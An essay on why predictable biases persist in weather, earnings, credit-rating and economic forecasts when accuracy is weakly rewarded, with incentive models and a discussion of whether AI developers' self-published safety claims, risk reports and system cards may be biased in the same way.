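# Why known biases in forecasts survive when accuracy is not rewarded, and whether AI safety claims share them

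## Predictable error and the claims AI companies make about safety

Directional bias is error that falls mostly on one side of the truth, so anyone who knows the history can predict its sign. It is common in professional forecasting. Stock analysts forecasting a year or more ahead tend to expect higher profits than companies later report, and planners of large projects tend to promise lower costs and earlier finishes than they deliver. Both tendencies have lasted for decades, even though many of the people who pay for the forecasts know about them. This is puzzling because if a class of estimates runs about a fifth too low, adding the missing amount takes no special skill, yet usually nobody does it.

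This puzzle matters for AI because the companies that build the most capable systems also write many of the main public assessments of how dangerous those systems are. Those assessments may or may not be biased in one direction. Older kinds of forecasts, whose biases people have had time to measure, give some idea of what to look for.

### Bias, noise and calibration

Suppose five jobs each cost 100. One estimator predicted 90, 115, 95, 108 and 92. Every estimate is wrong, but their average is 100. This kind of error, which scatters on both sides of the truth and averages out, is called noise. Raising or lowering every estimate by a fixed amount would only move the average away from 100. A second estimator predicted 75, 82, 78, 85 and 80 for the same jobs, all too low, with an average of 80. Adding 20 to each of these would reduce the largest error to 5.

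Statisticians often score such figures by the mean squared error, the average of the squared errors. It equals the square of the average error plus the variance, which measures the spread of the errors around that average. This gives 0 + 95.6 for the first estimator and 400 + 11.6 for the second, so the second is more than four times worse when uncorrected. Adding 20 to each of its estimates reduces its score to 11.6, making it about eight times better than the first. A stable, known bias is the easiest kind of error to remove, so it is harder to understand why one would survive.

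Probabilities need a different check, called calibration, because a single day's weather can't show whether a 20 percent chance of rain was right. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. It should have rained on one in five of the days when a forecaster said 20 percent. A forecaster who quotes the local average chance of rain every morning will be well calibrated, but the forecasts won't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella on a given day. Checking calibration requires a track record, meaning past claims set beside what happened.

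In *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, Bickel and Kim (2008) compared some 169,000 forecasts from the American broadcaster with rain-gauge data from 42 places over 14 months. When the Weather Channel gave a 20 percent chance of rain for the same day, it rained 5.5 percent of the time. Its same-day forecasts averaged 23.2 percent, but it rained only 18 percent of the time, and the excess reached 8.6 percentage points between April and September. The error was mostly in low-probability forecasts, and near-term forecasts between 40 and 90 percent were reliable.

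The statistician Nate Silver, in a book passage reproduced by the economics website Econlib, describes the bias towards rain as deliberate, because viewers curse a forecaster when rain ruins a picnic but shrug off an unexpectedly sunny day. Bruce Rose of the Weather Channel told Silver that without the bias "we'd probably be in trouble." Bickel and Kim, who had also worked closely with Rose, offered a more mundane explanation. The channel's forecasters changed a verbal description, such as "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", rather than entering probabilities, and software then made the smallest change to the underlying numbers that would fit the words. Anything up to 29 percent counted as dry, so the software seems to have treated all low values as much the same. The two explanations can both be true, but only Silver's is about motive, and we cannot tell from the size of the error how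 much the motive contributed.

The bias also changed over time. *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers* (Bickel, Floehr and Kim, 2011) repeated the analysis with data from 2008 to 2010 and 734 weather stations. The channel's next-day excess had shrunk from 6.4 points to 0.6 in the warm months but grown from 1.4 to 3.2 in the cool months. Three days ahead, the channel now predicted too little rain. The National Weather Service, the government forecaster, did so at every range studied, although the study counted its missing figures as zero, which would lower its average. A viewer who had learned from the earlier record to subtract a few points from the channel's three-day forecast would have been making it worse by 2009. Correcting a forecast by its past bias works only if the bias stays the same, which is one good reason not to do it automatically.

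It cannot be the whole reason. Where a bias keeps its sign for decades, even a crude correction would beat none.

### Three meanings of feedback

People use the word "feedback" for three separate events: the outcome becomes known, someone compares it with the claim, and the claimant gains or loses by the comparison. A bias can survive the first two if the third never happens, so a persistent bias doesn't show that the forecaster never found out about it.

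Whether it rained is known within hours. Checking the Weather Channel's forecasts against the weather took more effort because the channel did not archive them, so Bickel and Kim had to copy them from its website every day. Even after a calibration curve is published, a broadcaster loses nothing unless viewers or advertisers act on it.

During the Second World War, Kenneth Arrow, then a young statistician, found that the army's month-long weather forecasts were worthless and warned against using them. According to *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (Gardner and Tetlock, 2011), he was told that the commanding general already knew this, but "he needs them for planning purposes." Arrow had compared the forecasts with the outcomes, yet this changed nothing for the people who issued them or the general who used them. This is one anecdote, and it concerns useless forecasts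 rather than slanted ones, but an arrangement that lets useless forecasts continue will let slanted ones continue too.

Tetlock checked about 28,000 predictions made over a period of years by some 280 people whose work involved forecasting, including economists, journalists and intelligence analysts. The average expert did slightly better than random guessing and slightly worse than a simple rule that predicted more of the same. The volunteers were anonymous, so a poor score did not damage their standing with employers or readers. The worst performers relied on one big idea and were unusually confident. Tetlock called them hedgehogs, after a line of Greek poetry in which the hedgehog knows one big thing.

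Gardner and Tetlock themselves make the opposing case. Weather forecasters are among the best calibrated groups studied, and they credit this to the forecasters' habit of making explicit predictions and revising them in response to quick, clear results. So forecasters who are trying to be right do learn from outcomes and comparisons, but those whose employers want something other than accuracy learn much less.

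### What forecasts are for

The economist Robin Hanson took up that possibility in *Who Cares About Forecast Accuracy?* (2011), a reply to Gardner and Tetlock. Hanson had been trying to interest firms in internal prediction markets, in which employees bet on things like sales figures and completion dates. The firms mostly accepted that such forecasts would be cheap and more accurate than their own, but they still did not want them. Hanson also reports, from a well-connected journalist, that a large media firm in the Washington area had dropped a project to collect pundits' track records, supposedly because readers did not care.

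Hanson reasons that accurate forecasts are either harder to produce than they seem or less valuable to the buyer. Hanson allows for the first, since thinking about any time but the present may be harder than people admit, but spends most of the essay on the second. Pundits give readers entertainment and the pleasure of associating with someone impressive whose position is easy to name, which helps to explain the market for hedgehogs. Academics are rewarded for showing command of difficult methods. The most detailed explanation, which concerns managers, is that a large project needs a coalition of supporters, and a late, gloomy forecast can break it up. When a project fails, people look for someone to blame, so its manager has reason not to create a record showing that respected colleagues had doubts. Overconfident managers may even get more work out of a team, because they push harder once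 it falls behind.

Most of this evidence comes from a prediction market seller's own pitches and conversations, and a seller has an obvious reason to blame the customer. Others in the trade have described something similar. Eric Falkenstein, a former bank economist quoted in RealClearMarkets' *Why Do We Keep Paying for Econ. Forecasts?* (2011), recalled that the department's actual purpose was "to provide rationales for decisions already made." The economist John Cochrane, in another Cato Unbound reply, was more sympathetic to the buyers. He argued that economies are too tangled to predict in detail, and that the most useful thing an expert can offer is a simple picture with a few basic principles. On that view, buyers are getting an explanation, which is a reasonable thing to want.

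Neither reading fully explains why the errors are predictable. If nobody cares whether a forecast is accurate, its errors will persist, but they could go in any direction. Of Hanson's examples, the project manager comes closest to explaining the direction, because good news holds the coalition together and so bad news gets left out. To make accuracy matter, Hanson proposes that people not only record forecasts but also think less of those with poor records, as people in punctual societies think less of those who arrive late. Rivals and victims would then have a reason to keep track of those records. Hanson would start by legalising bets and making it shameful to refuse one.

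### What AI companies publish about risk

Here, a safety claim is a developer's published statement that a model's risk is below some level or that a safeguard works. Such claims appear in several kinds of document that are easy to confuse.

Most of these safety claims rest on a company policy that sets capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a model requires stronger protection. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, adopted its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* in July 2026. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them. A model reaches the threshold for automated research if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles for reasons that probably include such automation. The *Preparedness Framework*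 of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has two levels. OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches "High" until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks, and at "Critical" it must have safeguards in place even during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends the safeguards, company leaders accept or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of such policies, recommended more detail on the criteria the advisory group uses to judge a model's risk.

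Capability evaluations test how close a model is to a threshold. Company staff run most of them, and outside groups such as METR, which specialises in testing AI systems, run others. A score alone rarely settles whether a model has crossed a threshold, so evaluators also have to use judgment, and they can overestimate the risk as well as underestimate it. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) wrote in its log of policy changes that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of the research threshold, but that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and took assessments "more subjective than we would like." By August the company was even less confident about an unreleased model. Its most concrete task-based tests no longer registered improvements, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

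Developers publish these results in a system card when they release a model. The card describes what the model can do and how it behaved in testing, and supports the decision to release it with particular safeguards. For example, in its system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic judged that the previous model's biological safeguards were sufficient for the new one. It also raised its rating of catastrophic risk from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after recent incidents.

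A risk report covers the company rather than one model. Anthropic publishes one every three to six months and includes some models it uses only internally. Its own specialists draft the report and colleagues criticise the draft. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what development or deployment may follow. Anthropic commits to a full outside review only in some cases, chiefly when a report covers a model past the research threshold and also omits information that an outside researcher would need to judge the risk. It may seek one at other times, as it did for a trial version, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues' *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which it released with an internal review and an independent one by METR.

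The first full report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026), rated the risk of sabotage by the company's models "very low but not negligible", and gave the same rating to the risk that they would help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. It rated the risk from automated research "very low", and judged help with novel chemical and biological weapons "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty." From these ratings and the benefits it saw in its own work, Anthropic concluded that its development and deployment of AI to date passed a cost-benefit test for society.

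A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Its author breaks a top-level goal into narrower ones and attaches evidence to each, so that a critic can see which evidence supports which goal. The developer would normally write it, and the people deciding whether to allow that use, at the company or a regulator, would rely on it. Safety engineers brought the method to AI from other industries, and its form is not settled. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) is an attempt to rebuild the foundations of AI safety cases on established assurance practice. Anthropic has moved towards the same idea by recommending that developers make "a strong argument" for safety at each threshold, in place of fixed safety levels.

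Companies now also write some of this material in response to law. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate governance framework explaining how its practices align with California's frontier AI statute and the European Union's code of practice (OpenAI, 2026).

Optimism means error towards the outcome the claimant wants. An optimistic cost estimator underestimates the price, and a developer who is optimistic about safety understates risk. A company could equally overstate the danger of its models, out of caution or because alarm serves some purpose of its own, and a reader who corrected for optimism would then end up further from the truth. Developers write and approve most of these documents themselves, which gives them the opportunity, and perhaps a reason, to skew a rating. Only comparing the claims with later evidence can show whether they have done so, and in which direction.

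## Rewards that favour one direction of error

Hanson's project manager leaves out bad news because good news keeps a coalition together. We can use simple algebra to predict both the direction and the size of the bias that this kind of pressure causes.

### A claimant with two rewards

Suppose a claimant's best estimate of some figure is m and the claimant reports r. People who want accuracy impose a penalty of a(r − m)², which grows with the square of the gap between the report and the estimate. Someone else prefers high figures and pays b for every unit of r. The claimant's total reward is then

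−a(r − m)² + br.

Raising the report slightly brings in b per unit and costs 2a(r − m) per unit. The claimant does best where the two are equal, which happens at

r = m + b/(2a).

The bias is therefore b/(2a), whatever the value of m. It is upward when b is positive and downward when b is negative, as for a contractor who wins work by quoting low costs. In practice the penalty depends on the outcome, not on a private estimate. Chance then adds to the expected penalty, but by an amount the claimant cannot change, so the best report stays the same.

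Suppose an analyst expects a company to earn 200 cents a share, and that a is 1 and b is 10. Reporting 201 loses the analyst 1 point for inaccuracy and gains 10 for pleasing someone. Going from 204 to 205 loses another 9 points and gains another 10, but going on to 206 would lose 11 and gain only 10. The analyst therefore reports 205, the value given by the formula, and ends up 25 points better off than with an honest report.

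A squared penalty is almost flat near the truth, so a slight exaggeration is barely penalised. Any positive b therefore produces some bias, however heavily accuracy counts. With a at 10, the bias in this example is half a cent. With a at 0.1 it is 50 cents, and at 0.01 it is five dollars, for a company that the analyst expects to earn two dollars. The bias grows without limit as a falls towards zero, and at zero there is no best report, because a higher one always brings a larger reward. The bias depends only on the ratio of b to a, so doubling both leaves it unchanged.

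The formula leaves out other limits on real claimants, such as the law, their consciences and the need for a believable figure. It also leaves out readers who correct for the bias they expect.

### What brokerage houses rewarded

Stock analysts at brokerage houses work in roughly the situation the model describes. Their employers earn commissions when clients trade, and many also earn fees for underwriting (bringing a company's new shares to market). Optimistic forecasts help bring in both. But the investment funds that read the research want to know what a company will earn.

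Hong and Kubik (2003), in *Analyzing the Analysts*, examined which of these the houses rewarded. Their database held earnings forecasts by 12,336 analysts at 619 brokerage houses, covering 8,441 American companies between 1983 and 2000. They had no data on pay, so they followed job moves. Each year they classed the top ten or so houses in *Institutional Investor* magazine's ranking as high-status and the rest as low-status. The high-status houses employed about 23 percent of analysts and paid far better. A move from a low-status house to a high-status one counted as a step up, and the reverse as a step down.

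Hong and Kubik scored accuracy by ranking all the analysts covering the same company by the size of their errors, converting the ranks to a scale from 0 to 100, and averaging each analyst's results over three years. Ranking within each company avoided penalising analysts who covered unpredictable ones. The optimism score was the share of an analyst's forecasts that exceeded the other analysts' average for the same company. Among analysts with enough history to score, 2.73 percent of those at low-status houses moved up in a typical year, and 7.77 percent of those at high-status houses moved down. Hong and Kubik then estimated how much an extreme score changed those chances, allowing for experience, employer, year and the kind of companies covered.

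| Analyst's score | Chance of moving up | Chance of moving down |
|---|---|---|
| Least accurate tenth | 52% lower | 62% higher |
| Most accurate tenth | 41% higher | 32% lower (not significant) |
| Most optimistic tenth, at equal accuracy | 90% higher | 38% lower |
| Least optimistic tenth, at equal accuracy | 6% lower (not significant) | 10% higher (not significant) |

According to the paper's introduction, the most accurate analysts are 52 percent more likely to move up, but in the detailed results 52 percent is how much less likely the least accurate analysts are to move up. Optimism raises the yearly chance of moving up by 90 percent, which is a large relative increase, but only from just under 3 in 100 to about 5 in 100.

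Optimists also tended to be less accurate. The average forecast was already above what companies went on to earn, so an analyst who went higher still was usually further from actual earnings. Extreme optimism thus reduced accuracy but was also rewarded in its own right, much as in the model.

Accuracy mattered less for analysts who covered companies their own house had underwritten. For an analyst who covered no such companies, being in the least accurate tenth raised the yearly chance of moving to a lower-status house by about six percentage points. If such companies made up 5 percent of the analyst's list, the increase was about two points smaller. Extreme optimism lowered the chance of moving down by 1.7 points for an analyst with no such companies, and by about three points more for an analyst with 5 percent. Both differences are shaky, since they are significant only at the 10 percent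 level. The general reward for optimism did not depend on underwriting, however, since optimistic analysts at low-status houses, which did little underwriting, still moved up.

All this is evidence about incentives. An analyst who sincerely believed in every stock would have received the same promotions as one who inflated the figures, and optimistic analysts may also have been better at selling. Hong and Kubik suggest that writing a convincing optimistic report takes some skill, which, along with conscience, may be why more analysts did not simply publish higher numbers.

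### Pleasing the company, and the next employer

Analysts' audience also includes executives of the companies they cover, whose preferences change during the year. After one set of results comes out, executives can usually sell some of their own shares, so they prefer high forecasts that support the price. Just before the next results, they prefer a low forecast that the company can beat. In the model, b is positive at the start of the year and negative at the end.

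Ke and Yu (2006), in *The Effect of Issuing Biased Earnings Forecasts on Analysts' Access to Management*, compared analysts' first and last forecasts of a company's annual earnings with the earnings it reported, using data from 1983 to mid-2000. Analysts who started too high and finished at or below the reported figure made more accurate final forecasts than their rivals and were less likely to lose their jobs. Ke and Yu's explanation is that executives rewarded these analysts with private information, which was easier to do before a rule banned selective disclosure in October 2000. This would explain why the effects were generally stronger where insiders were selling heavily, since executives had more to gain from the forecasts, and where earnings were hard to predict, since private information was more useful to analysts. The effects also appeared at brokers with no investment banking business.

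If this is right, accuracy and bias are not always opposed, because an analyst could improve the final forecast by making a worse early one. The effect on jobs was modest, though. Following the pattern one standard deviation more often (a typical amount of variation between analysts) lowered the yearly chance of losing a job by about one percentage point, from an average of 15 percent. Most analysts did not follow the pattern, and forecasts that were too high at both the start and the end of the year were more common.

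Ke and Yu also report, in a footnote, that analysts who were simply more optimistic than the consensus were more likely to lose their jobs. This seems to conflict with Hong and Kubik's finding, perhaps partly because the studies counted different things. Most of the people Ke and Yu classed as fired had disappeared from the database, and some may have left for better jobs, while Hong and Kubik followed analysts who moved between brokerage houses. Optimism could help analysts who stay in the profession advance while making others more likely to leave it. Neither study settles this, so the career value of plain optimism is less certain than it appears from the 90 percent figure.

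Analysts who cover banks have a further reason to please the companies they write about, because some of those companies might hire them. In *Career Concerns of Banking Analysts*, Horton, Serafeim and Wu (2017) compared the same analysts' forecasts for banks that have stock research departments and for firms that don't. The analysts were relatively more optimistic about the potential employers at the start of the year and relatively more pessimistic about them by the end. Those who showed this pattern most strongly were also more likely to move to a more prestigious bank.

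Horton and colleagues studied the years 1999 to 2006, which include the Global Settlement of 2003, in which ten of the largest banks paid nearly $1.4 billion over biased research. The settlement separated research departments from investment bankers and stopped banks from openly funding research out of underwriting fees. Banks cut research spending by more than 40 percent from its 2000 level and shed 15 to 20 percent of their analysts. Horton and colleagues reasoned that these changes could weaken the pattern, because analysts worried about keeping their jobs might avoid risky favours, or strengthen it, because scarcer openings might make a good impression on another bank more valuable. The pattern became stronger after the settlement.

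The comparison covers only forecasts about possible employers, so it does not show that the settlement made stock research more biased overall. But it does show that b is hard to fix by rule, since the regulators targeted the money from underwriting and analysts still hoped for better jobs.

### Punishing pessimism at a rating agency

Credit rating agencies have a similar conflict. Investors use their ratings to judge whether a company will repay its bonds, but that company usually pays for the rating. Kisgen, Osborn and Reuter (2016), in *Analyst Promotions within Credit Rating Agencies*, followed 177 analysts at Moody's, one of the largest agencies, between 2002 and 2011, and found 102 promotions and 45 departures that looked unfavourable.

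The study's main measure of accuracy was based on whether share prices reacted strongly to an analyst's ratings and whether the rival agency S&P, after disagreeing with Moody's, later moved towards the Moody's rating. Analysts counted as pessimistic if they often downgraded companies that S&P left alone, or rated companies below the level that a statistical model predicted from the companies' finances. An increase of one standard deviation in accuracy made a good career outcome about 60 percent more likely, while the same increase in pessimism made it about 30 percent less likely.

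Pessimistic analysts at Moody's lost out, but optimistic ones gained nothing measurable. At the brokerage houses, extreme optimists gained, while extreme pessimists lost nothing measurable. Both patterns give an analyst who could defend either of two ratings a reason to choose the kinder one. Moody's also seems to have penalised some pessimism that gave investors new information. Analysts whose downgrades caused the sharpest falls in share prices did worse afterwards, even though a sharp fall suggests that the downgrade was news to investors. And when Moody's alone downgraded a company, that company was 52 percent more likely to have a new analyst the following year.

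Kisgen and colleagues mainly studied what Moody's rewarded, and their results do not show that its ratings were too high. The agency's ratings in the sample were slightly lower on average than S&P's, but S&P faced the same conflict, so both agencies could have been too generous.

### Publicity spreads forecasts out

Some rewards that compete with accuracy can push forecasts in either direction. In *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, Laster, Bennett and Geoum modelled economists whose employers want both small errors and the publicity that goes to whoever turns out to be right. If several economists are right, they share the publicity, so each has an incentive to make a forecast that differs from the others.

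Suppose 100 forecasters all agree that growth has a 50 percent chance of being 2 percent, and a 25 percent chance each of being 1 percent or 3 percent. If only accuracy counts, all of them predict 2 percent. If only publicity counts, 50 predict 2 percent, 25 predict 1 percent and 25 predict 3 percent. Nobody can then gain by switching, because each has the same expected share of the publicity. When both count, how tightly the forecasts cluster around 2 percent depends on the ratio between the two rewards. Half of the forecasters may be publishing numbers they think unlikely, but the average forecast still matches the growth they all expect.

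The paper tests this on 1,197 forecasts of American economic growth from a survey covering 1976 to 1995. Forecasts from independent consultants, who need publicity most, differed from the average forecast by a mean of 0.82 percentage points. Those from industrial companies, which use forecasts mainly for their own planning, differed by 0.37. The type of employer explained about 10 percent of the variation in how far forecasters were from the average, but less than 1 percent of the variation in whether they were high or low. The average forecast was also more accurate than 37 of the 38 forecasters with long enough records.

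Laster and colleagues accept that their evidence is indirect, and consultants may have had more unusual models or less skill. Still, their incentives differ from the analysts' in a useful way. Publicity rewards forecasts that differ from other people's, so individuals deviate on purpose, but their errors fall on both sides. A reward for high numbers, like the analysts', pushes everyone's forecasts up, and averaging more of them does not remove that bias.

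### Analysts' forecasts now

Analysts' bias towards high earnings forecasts looks smaller today, at least for large American companies. In *Earnings Forecasts*, Batchelor (2017) described forecasts as consistently too high early in the year and only partly corrected later, and blamed misplaced incentives. But at the end of 2023, analysts' combined estimate of 2024 earnings for the S&P 500, an index of large companies, was only 0.6 percent too high, according to Butters (2025) of the financial data company FactSet.

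One good year proves little, but the cuts that analysts usually make during a quarter, as optimistic early estimates come down, have shrunk over fifteen years. In the spring of 2026 FactSet put the average cut over a quarter's first two months at 1.6 percent for the previous five years, 2.2 percent for the previous ten and 2.6 percent for the previous fifteen. These periods overlap, and separating them gives an average cut of about 3.4 percent in the earliest five years, 2.8 percent in the next five and 1.6 percent in the latest.

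In 2026, however, analysts raised their estimates of earnings per share (EPS) by 3.4 percent during the second quarter (Butters, *Analysts Made Largest Increases to Quarterly EPS Estimates for S&P 500 Companies*, 2026). In July and August they raised third-quarter estimates by 1.2 percent (Butters, *Analysts Increasing EPS Estimates for S&P 500 Companies For 2nd Straight Quarter*, 2026). Unexpectedly strong profits would produce the same increases even if analysts' habits had not changed. Revisions are also a poor measure of error, since an analyst who cuts a forecast to a level the company can easily beat has replaced an optimistic bias with a pessimistic one.

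Totals for an index of large companies can also hide optimism about other companies. UCLA Anderson Review, a business school's research magazine, describes work that found analysts' optimism was concentrated on the financially weakest companies. Almost all of those with credit ratings of CCC+ or worse, which signal serious distress, started out among the stocks that analysts favoured most. Such companies' earnings are often hard to predict, so the finding fits the model if people forgive a bad forecast more readily when it could have been bad luck. The penalty a would then be smallest for the companies where investors most need accurate forecasts.

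### Direction follows the penalty

Even when nobody pays for a particular answer, a bias can arise if one kind of mistake is penalised more than the other. Suppose a forecaster must announce either rain or a dry day, and receives four complaints for unforecast rain but one for a false alarm. If the chance of rain is p, announcing a dry day brings 4p complaints on average and announcing rain brings 1 − p, so the forecaster does better to announce rain whenever p is above 20 percent. On days with a 30 percent chance, the forecaster will therefore announce rain and be wrong seven times in ten, and every error will be a false alarm. If both mistakes brought the same number of complaints, the forecaster would announce rain only above 50 percent.

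Silver thought this kind of motive led the Weather Channel to forecast too much rain. The National Weather Service, which does not depend on viewers or advertisers, showed no such bias.

By contrast, *Accuracy of Forecasts in Strategic Intelligence* (2014), by David Mandel and Alan Barnes, found that 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports were underconfident overall. The analysts were good at telling which events would happen, but events they called likely happened more often than they had forecast, and events they called unlikely happened less often. The tendency was stronger in forecasts that mattered more for policy. A likely reason is that a confident forecast that fails hurts an analyst more than a cautious one that succeeds helps, though the study did not measure rewards.

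Caution of this kind pulls both high and low probabilities towards the middle, so it does not make an intelligence service consistently alarmist or complacent. Fear of blame can create a consistent bias, however, when the blame is one-sided. Someone who expects to be blamed for every missed danger but never for a false alarm has as much reason to overstate danger as a broker's analyst has to overstate profits.

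### Employers rewarded accuracy too

Research directors at brokerage houses have long objected to this account. They say that analysts are valuable only if institutional investors trust them, and that investors trust analysts who make the right calls. The evidence supports the directors more than their critics expected. Hong and Kubik found clear rewards for accuracy. In Ke and Yu's data, analysts who were one standard deviation more accurate were 3.9 percentage points less likely to lose their jobs, about four times the effect of following the pattern that executives liked. At Moody's, accuracy counted for roughly twice as much as pessimism.

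Forecasts can be biased even when accuracy carries the larger reward. In the worked example, an analyst who reports 20 cents too much loses 400 points for inaccuracy and gains only 200 for pleasing someone. Comparing large errors with small ones would correctly show that accuracy matters more, yet the best report would still be 5 cents too high. Houses seem to have treated errors in a similar way. The least accurate tenth of analysts moved down much more often, but there was little difference between the middle ranks. A small exaggeration was therefore much less risky for an analyst than a disastrous forecast.

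How employers judge accuracy also matters. Hong and Kubik found that an analyst's rank among people covering the same company predicted job moves, but the absolute size of the analyst's errors did not. Judging by rank is partly sensible, since some companies are harder to forecast. But if every analyst covering a company is 5 cents too high, the ranking is the same as if they had all been honest, so nobody is penalised for the shared error. A lone honest analyst would still rise in the ranking, so some pressure to be accurate remains.

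The relative strength of the rewards for accuracy and optimism can change while both remain in place. Between 1986 and 1995, being in the least accurate tenth raised an analyst's yearly chance of a step down by 8.1 percentage points. From 1996 to 2000, during the stock market boom and its peak, it raised that chance by 4.6 points. The protection that extreme optimism gave against a step down seems to have grown from about two points to about four, but that change could be random variation.

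Accuracy seems to have counted for less in promotions at Moody's after September 2007, when the American securities regulator began annual audits of rating agencies. The evidence is weak, and the financial crisis arrived at the same time. The auditors checked whether agencies followed their own published methods, not whether the ratings were right, so analysts may have had more to gain from following procedure and less from being accurate.

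These studies can't be used to estimate b/(2a), because they compare groups of analysts and do not measure how much an analyst gains or loses from an extra cent of optimism. They do support the formula's main implication, that knowing an employer rewards accuracy is not enough to rule out bias. The bias depends on how large that reward is relative to what the claimant gains from a particular answer. Doubling the penalty for error halves the bias without eliminating it, and the penalty needed to make the bias acceptably small depends on b, which outsiders can rarely observe.

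## Why readers' discounting does not remove the bias

Readers discount a claim when they correct it for the bias they expect in it. Even if readers always discounted by the right amount, so that exaggeration fooled nobody, claimants could have just as much reason to exaggerate as if readers didn't discount at all.

Suppose the true figure is 10, and claimants know this but readers don't. If every claimant reports 13, readers who have learned to expect the exaggeration subtract 3 and get the right answer. But if one claimant honestly reports 10, readers subtract 3 from that too and conclude that the figure is 7.

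If the penalty a is 1 and the reward b is 6, for example, the formula for the biased report gives an exaggeration of 3. Now suppose b rewards what readers believe instead of the report itself. The claimant then gets 6 points for each unit that readers believe, minus the square of the exaggeration.

| Claimant's report | Readers believe the report | Readers subtract 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (honest) | 60 points | 42 points |
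| 13 | 69 points | 51 points |

In both columns, a claimant who reports 13 gets 9 points more than one who reports honestly, because the subtraction lowers the score by the same 18 points whatever the report. If everybody stopped exaggerating and readers trusted them, each claimant would get 60 instead of 51. But any claimant could then go back to 13 and get 69. Readers can't end the exaggeration on their own either, since a reader who stops subtracting while claimants still report 13 will end up with an estimate that is 3 too high.

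### Signal jamming

Economists call this signal jamming. Stein (1989), in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, used it to answer the economist Michael Jensen. Jensen argued that because nobody can systematically fool the stock market, managers who care about the share price have no reason to sacrifice the future for higher earnings today.

In Stein's model, managers can raise this year's earnings by giving up something worth more next year, such as good service that wins loyal clients. Investors can't tell spending of that kind from ordinary running costs. They do understand the managers' motives, however, so they work out how much the company has in effect borrowed from next year, subtract it and price the shares correctly. Managers borrow anyway, because investors will subtract the same amount whether or not a particular company has done so. They stop when an extra dollar of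 earnings this year costs

(1 + r)/(1 − π) × (1 + πα/r)

dollars next year. Here r is the return investors require, π is the fraction of their own shares that managers sell at the current price, and α is the weight investors give this year's earnings when predicting later ones. Managers who sell no shares don't borrow at all. If r and π are both 10 percent and α is one half, managers keep borrowing until the extra dollar costs $1.83. They would therefore turn down hidden investments that return 80 percent, although investors ask for only 10. The share price is right throughout, but the company is poorer.

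The pressure is weaker where current earnings are a poor guide to the future, as with a start-up whose main product doesn't exist yet. A money manager told Stein that analysts of such companies joke that they don't worry about current earnings until those earnings turn positive.

Stein credits Bengt Holmström with a similar model of the labour market, published in 1982 and again in 1999. Employers in Holmström's model judge ability from output, and workers put in extra effort that the employers have already allowed for. In both models, the reader can't see the exaggeration but knows enough about what the claimant gains and loses by exaggerating to calculate the amount exactly.

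### Cheap talk

In those models, exaggeration has a downside for the claimant, which limits it. Without that downside, readers can't correct for exaggeration by subtracting a fixed amount, because the claimant can always add the same amount back. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyzes what information such "cheap talk" can still convey. In its model, the claimant knows more than the reader and wants the reader to act on a figure somewhat different from the true one. The reader knows this, and in equilibrium the claimant reveals only the range in which the true figure lies.

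If a figure is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and a claimant wants the reader's estimate to be 10 too high, the most the claimant can credibly convey is whether the figure is below or above 30. The reader then estimates 15 or 65, the middle of the range indicated. A claimant whose figure is exactly 30 would like an estimate of 40, which is 25 away from both, so they have no preference between the two messages. If the figure is lower, the claimant does better by saying "low", and if it is higher, by saying "high", so there is no reason to lie. A claimant who wanted the estimate to be only 5 too high could credibly distinguish three ranges, while one who wanted it 25 too high could credibly convey nothing.

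The reader is still right on average, but can't tell a figure of 35 from one of 95.

Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sorensen (2013) explain in *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* that information can also be lost when forecasters want only to look well informed. Suppose public information suggests growth of 2 percent, a forecaster's private information suggests 4 percent, and the two deserve equal weight. The honest forecast is 3. If the market expects honesty, it will infer the private figure of 4 and later compare it with actual growth, which the forecaster expects to be 3. The forecaster would therefore look better informed by forecasting 2.5, because the market would then infer a private figure of 3. A rational market anticipates this, so it can trust the forecast to reveal whether the private figure is above or below the public one, but not by how much.

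Readers are better off when they can check claims. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with a line of models, begun in 1981, in which claimants can withhold information but can't lie, because readers can verify anything claimants disclose.

### Readers who take claims literally

All these readers understand the claimant's motives, but many real readers don't seem to. Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2004), in *Are Investors Naive About Incentives?*, compared how large and small investors on the New York Stock Exchange reacted to analysts' recommendations. They used trade size as an imperfect guide to who was trading, attributing trades below $20,000 to individuals and trades above $50,000 to institutions, and leaving out those in between. Fewer than 5 percent of some 121,000 recommendations between 1993 and 2002 were "sell" or "strong sell". Analysts whose banks had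 underwritten the company's shares or bonds were even more positive than other analysts.

Large investors sold when an analyst said "hold" and traded as usual on a "buy". They bought only on a "strong buy" from an analyst with no underwriting connection. Small investors bought on a "buy", traded as usual on a "hold", and reacted the same way whether or not the analyst had an underwriting connection.

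Small investors probably didn't take recommendations literally only because they didn't know which analysts had a conflict of interest. Recommendations were too positive on average, so a cautious reader would have marked them all down. Small investors also didn't respond differently to brokerages that never underwrote anything, even though these are easy to identify. Portfolios that followed the recommendations literally did worse than the market. The published version, Malmendier and Shanthikumar's *Are small investors naive about incentives?* (2007), kept the finding that large traders adjust their response downwards. Mikhail, Walther and Willis (2007) also found that large investors made money by trading on revised recommendations, while small investors lost money.

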